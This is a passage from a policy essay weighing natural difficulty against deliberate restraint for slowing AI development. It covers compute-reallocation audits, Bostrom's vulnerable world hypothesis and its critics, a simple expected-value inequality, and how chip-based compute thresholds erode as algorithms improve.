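That lead also limits what Anthropic or the United States can achieve alone. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. It would therefore probably require an agreement with China. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China was determined to race, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

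The strongest advantage of restraint is that people can choose what to slow. Difficulty may slow safety research more than it slows the development of stronger models, and nobody can choose to reverse that. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies move chips from making AI more capable to other work. In their example, a company that isn't holding back uses 66% of its compute to make AI more capable. Under the proposal, it would use 20% for that, 51% for serving customers, and 29% for other work, such as safety research and monitoring.

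Companies would log every job that runs on their chips, and auditors would check the logs. Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version of this system couldn't withstand a company trying to cheat, but they think further measures could keep the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to detect a cut from 66% to 20%. Sorting the jobs may be harder than counting them, because some research serves both purposes. For example, a better way to find errors in a model's reasoning helps people both monitor the model and train a stronger one.

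### What each costs, and who answers for it

Slower AI development delays the benefits of AI, whether difficulty or restraint causes the slowdown. Amodei, who thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI would lead to a cure for a disease that kills 500,000 people a year, delaying the cure by a year would mean about 500,000 more deaths. Restraint therefore causes some harm even when it works perfectly, and that harm is unnecessary if difficulty would have kept the pace manageable anyway.

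Restraint also gives power to whoever enforces it. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could let a government slow research at every company except one it favors. But they expect an intelligence explosion to weaken checks on power too, since courts, rivals and other branches of government can restrain someone only if that person can't vastly outthink them. If a government avoids restraint for fear of concentrating power, and difficulty doesn't slow AI development, power could end up more concentrated.

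Nobody is to blame when a problem turns out to be hard, but if regulators delay a useful product, the people who wanted it know whom to complain to, and voters can replace the officials responsible. This accountability gives officials a reason to avoid restraint, but it also makes their mistakes easier to correct. Relying on difficulty is also a decision, though it looks like doing nothing. A town council that builds no levee because the river has never reached the houses is still responsible if they flood.

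Voluntary restraint by companies is less accountable than a law. Anthropic's managers chose to delay their model and can choose when to end the delay, and the public has no vote on whether six weeks is enough.

### If atomic bombs had been easy to make

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial inventions), and some have been gray (moderately harmful inventions and mixed blessings). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than careful policy.

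In Nick Bostrom's main thought experiment, Leo Szilard realizes in the 1930s that anyone can cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard wants other physicists to keep quiet, but he can't persuade many of them without explaining the danger, which would spread the secret. Even if the American government then bans nuclear physics, some of the students forced out of the field work out why, and scientists in other countries make the discovery on their own.

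Once a few cities have blown up, governments might ban glass and seize batteries, but pieces of glass would still be everywhere. In Bostrom's optimistic version, police constantly raid homes, people flee the cities and nobody uses electricity. In the pessimistic version, society collapses until no one can build a bomb.

Bostrom concludes, "We were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard." Atomic bombs need fissile material, which is very hard to make. No one arranged this difficulty or knew about it when Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

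The general claim, which Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis, is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilization will at some point become extremely likely, unless countries become much better at preventing crimes and at cooperating with one another. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the deaths of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it is true.

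The thought experiment counts against relying on difficulty, because the difficulty of one invention is no evidence that the next will be difficult. It also shows how much restraint depends on difficulty. The treaties and inspections that limited the spread of nuclear weapons would have been useless if people could have made the bombs from glass and batteries.

People can sometimes choose to keep a dangerous thing difficult. Bostrom's example is research on enriching uranium with lasers, which could let countries make bomb material with less energy or in smaller plants. He thinks scientists should not pursue this research, since slightly cheaper nuclear power wouldn't make up for the danger.

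### Objections to Bostrom's argument

If almost anyone could use a black ball, stopping every attempt would require watching almost everyone. Bostrom imagines a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone must wear around their neck. AI would analyze the recordings and alert an officer to anything suspicious. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of the world's output.

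Bostrom describes this system without recommending it or judging whether its benefits outweigh its dangers. He concedes that it could protect tyrants from rebellion and make people blandly conventional, and that if bad people captured a world government, there might be no way to recover. But he argues that such a system would take years to build, whereas a black ball might give only days of warning, so it could be too late to start building once the danger was proven.

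Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object that somebody would have to decide what threatens "humanity" and what to do about it, and that in practice this could be a "global security elite" from countries that are already powerful. They also point out that an emergency measure against a definite threat can end when the threat does, but there will always be some possible future risk to justify another measure. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that surveillance would limit free thought even if good people ran it and everyone had agreed to it democratically. These are strong objections to universal surveillance, but not to Bostrom's point about luck.

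The economist Robin Hanson questions whether the danger is growing. In a reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says he has yet to see data showing that small groups can do more and more damage. He also worries that extreme, unlikely cases make a bad basis for policy, particularly if people look only for cases that call for more government. His first point is the weaker one. Although a steady trend would be good evidence of growing danger, the lack of one is weak evidence of safety, because a single discovery could change the situation. For example, nobody could have predicted fission from a chart of how destructive weapons had been up to 1937.

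In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković argues that inventions aren't random draws from an urn, because each one builds on others. He argues that researchers could therefore map the possible technologies and find the black balls before anyone draws them. Biologists did something like this when they warned against mirror bacteria about a decade before anyone was likely to make them. But a map can only include what its makers can imagine. Rutherford, for example, would have marked atomic energy as a dead end in 1933.

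Ćirković also fears that oppressive surveillance would create more people who want to destroy everything. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards kill her father and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel isn't evidence that this happens often. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of such people would reduce the risk from a weapon that is easy to make by only 5% or 10%, since a few would be enough. By the same reasoning, adding to their number might not increase the risk by much.

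### The choice as an inequality

A simple formula shows what people need to believe to favor restraint. Let p be the chance that difficulty alone keeps AI's pace manageable, and q the chance that restraint works if difficulty doesn't. L is the loss that restraint would avert, and c is what restraint costs, in the same units. Without restraint, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L. Restraint removes a share q of it, so it pays when:

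(1 − p) × q × L > c

Suppose p is 0.8, L is 100 and c is 3. If q is 0.3, the expected benefit of restraint is 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6, which is twice the cost. If q is 0.1, the benefit is only 2, so restraint isn't worth it. The break-even value of q is 0.15. Someone who is 80% sure that difficulty will be enough should therefore still favor restraint, as long as it has a better than 15% chance of working when needed.

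The three main views about the pace of AI can share the same L and c and still reach different conclusions. The values of p and q below are only illustrations:

| View | p | q | Expected benefit | Worth a cost of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty will keep the pace manageable | 0.98 | 0.3 | 0.6 | No |
| People must set the pace | 0.3 | 0.3 | 21 | Yes |
| Restraint will not hold | 0.3 | 0.03 | 2.1 | No |

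People who rely on difficulty to slow AI and people who expect restraint to fail both reject restraint, but for nearly opposite reasons. New evidence that AI research was speeding itself up should change the minds of the first group. It would do little to persuade the second group, who would need to see rivals keep an agreement.

People also disagree about L and c. If L were 1,000 instead of 100, restraint would be the better choice in all three rows, which is why someone who fears human extinction may support an agreement that will probably fail. But a large enough L can justify almost any sacrifice on the basis of a guess. Hanson raises this worry about extreme cases.

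The formula also leaves out any harm that failed restraint does beyond its cost. A careful developer who stops may let a careless one take the lead, or progress held back during a pause may arrive all at once. If restraint has a 2% chance of causing a loss of 100 that wouldn't have happened otherwise, this adds 2 to its cost. With q at 0.3, restraint is still worthwhile in the first example, but its benefit is 6 against a cost of 5.

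The values of p and q can also change. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a set probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. Their beliefs matter too. If every government assumes that the others will cheat, none will pay for inspectors, and q will be low partly because governments expected it to be.

Timing may be the most important thing the formula leaves out. Suppose that q is only 0.1, but governments can wait to see whether difficulty limits the pace of AI development, and impose restraint only if it doesn't. The expected benefit is still 2, but the expected cost falls from 3 to 0.6 because restraint is needed in only 20% of cases. So although restraint isn't worth starting immediately, preparing for it is worthwhile if the preparations cost less than 1.4.

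This works only if the warning comes early enough. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. In simulations, the method could reliably detect a doubling of the pace of progress within two to three months. A real acceleration might be more gradual and harder to detect, and governments rarely complete negotiations within three months. Barnett adds that nobody knows where the points of no return are, so people may recognize one only after passing it. The means of enforcing restraint would therefore have to exist before the warning came.

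### Using scarce chips to enforce restraint

Advanced chips could serve as a point of control for AI, as fissile material did for nuclear weapons, because frontier developers need many of them and few factories can make them. Only a handful of suppliers make the high-bandwidth memory and the machines that print the finest circuits, too.

Barnett describes how such a system could work. Governments would ban training runs above a certain amount of compute, called a compute threshold. They would gather all large groups of AI chips into data centers that inspectors could monitor, and track new chips from the factory to make sure they went there. They would also restrict research into ways around the limit, and let rival countries verify all of this.

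*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that compute thresholds are a practical stand-in for risk. Arithmetic operations are countable, a developer knows roughly how many a training run will take before starting it, and every frontier model needs a lot of them. People could keep using existing models, so they would give up less under restraint.

Inspectors would need to tell whether a chip was training a new model or running an old one, and Barnett says the technology for this isn't yet reliable enough to withstand a determined government. If countries didn't trust it, they could switch off the chips and let rivals check. That would be simple to verify but very expensive, since it would also stop the chips' useful work.

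The system has to stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running the finished model takes only a few. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even if a country deleted every copy of a dangerous model it had trained, it could not prove this to its rivals.

### How compute thresholds erode

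Better algorithms gradually undo this kind of control. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would therefore take 10^26 ÷ 36, or about 3 × 10^24, two years from now. The table shows how many Nvidia H100 chips it would take to train the same model in three months:

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100 chips for a three-month run |
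|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 25 |

A data center with 32,000 of these chips is hard to hide, but 25 chips could fit in an ordinary office, and finding them might take the kind of searches that make Bostrom's surveillance so unattractive. As training gets easier, restraint has to become more intrusive to be as effective.

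If inspectors could reliably find any group of more than 900 chips, they could prevent others from training this model for about two years. Barnett cites estimates of yearly efficiency gains from threefold to sixtyfold. The same inspectors would have three years and three months at the lowest rate and less than 11 months at the highest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore concludes that monitoring has to cover more and more chips over time, or a great many from the start.

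Governments can lower a threshold as algorithms improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that a panel of experts regularly revise the limits, and notes that the European Commission can already update the thresholds in the European Union's AI law without full parliamentary approval. But each reduction brings more universities, ordinary companies and harmless models under the rule.

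Developers can also make a model stronger without a large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several ways, such as letting a model work on each problem for longer or training a small model on the answers of a large one. Adapting a finished model to a new purpose typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain it. The paper quotes a critic named Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

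Anthropic's disclosure of how little compute most of its 2026 models needed made this problem more urgent. The LessWrong user backslashN points out that one plan for an international slowdown would have made new algorithms public, on the assumption that inspectors would watch every group of chips large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need much less compute than the planners assumed, a hidden project could use the published algorithms sooner.

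Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replies that it depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods found since then would cut this to about 10^26, with stronger models still needing more. If so, a threshold could keep covering the most advanced models for some time, even as it stopped covering copies of older ones. That would be enough to slow the development of more advanced models, but not to prevent other people from obtaining abilities that already exist.

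The table may also exaggerate how fast small projects catch up, since many past improvements help less in smaller training runs. Restricting compute may slow algorithmic progress too, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* notes. If limits on experiments reduced the yearly gain from sixfold to twofold, the inspectors in the example would have more than five years instead of two.

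Barnett wants governments to start now with steps that don't yet limit anyone's research. New chips could report their location, and small buyers could rent computing power from large data centers instead of owning chips. These steps would preserve the option of restraint at a fairly low cost, so they make sense even for people who think difficulty will probably be enough. However, location reporting gives governments a new way to watch chip owners, and if most people can only rent AI chips, the few companies that own them gain power.
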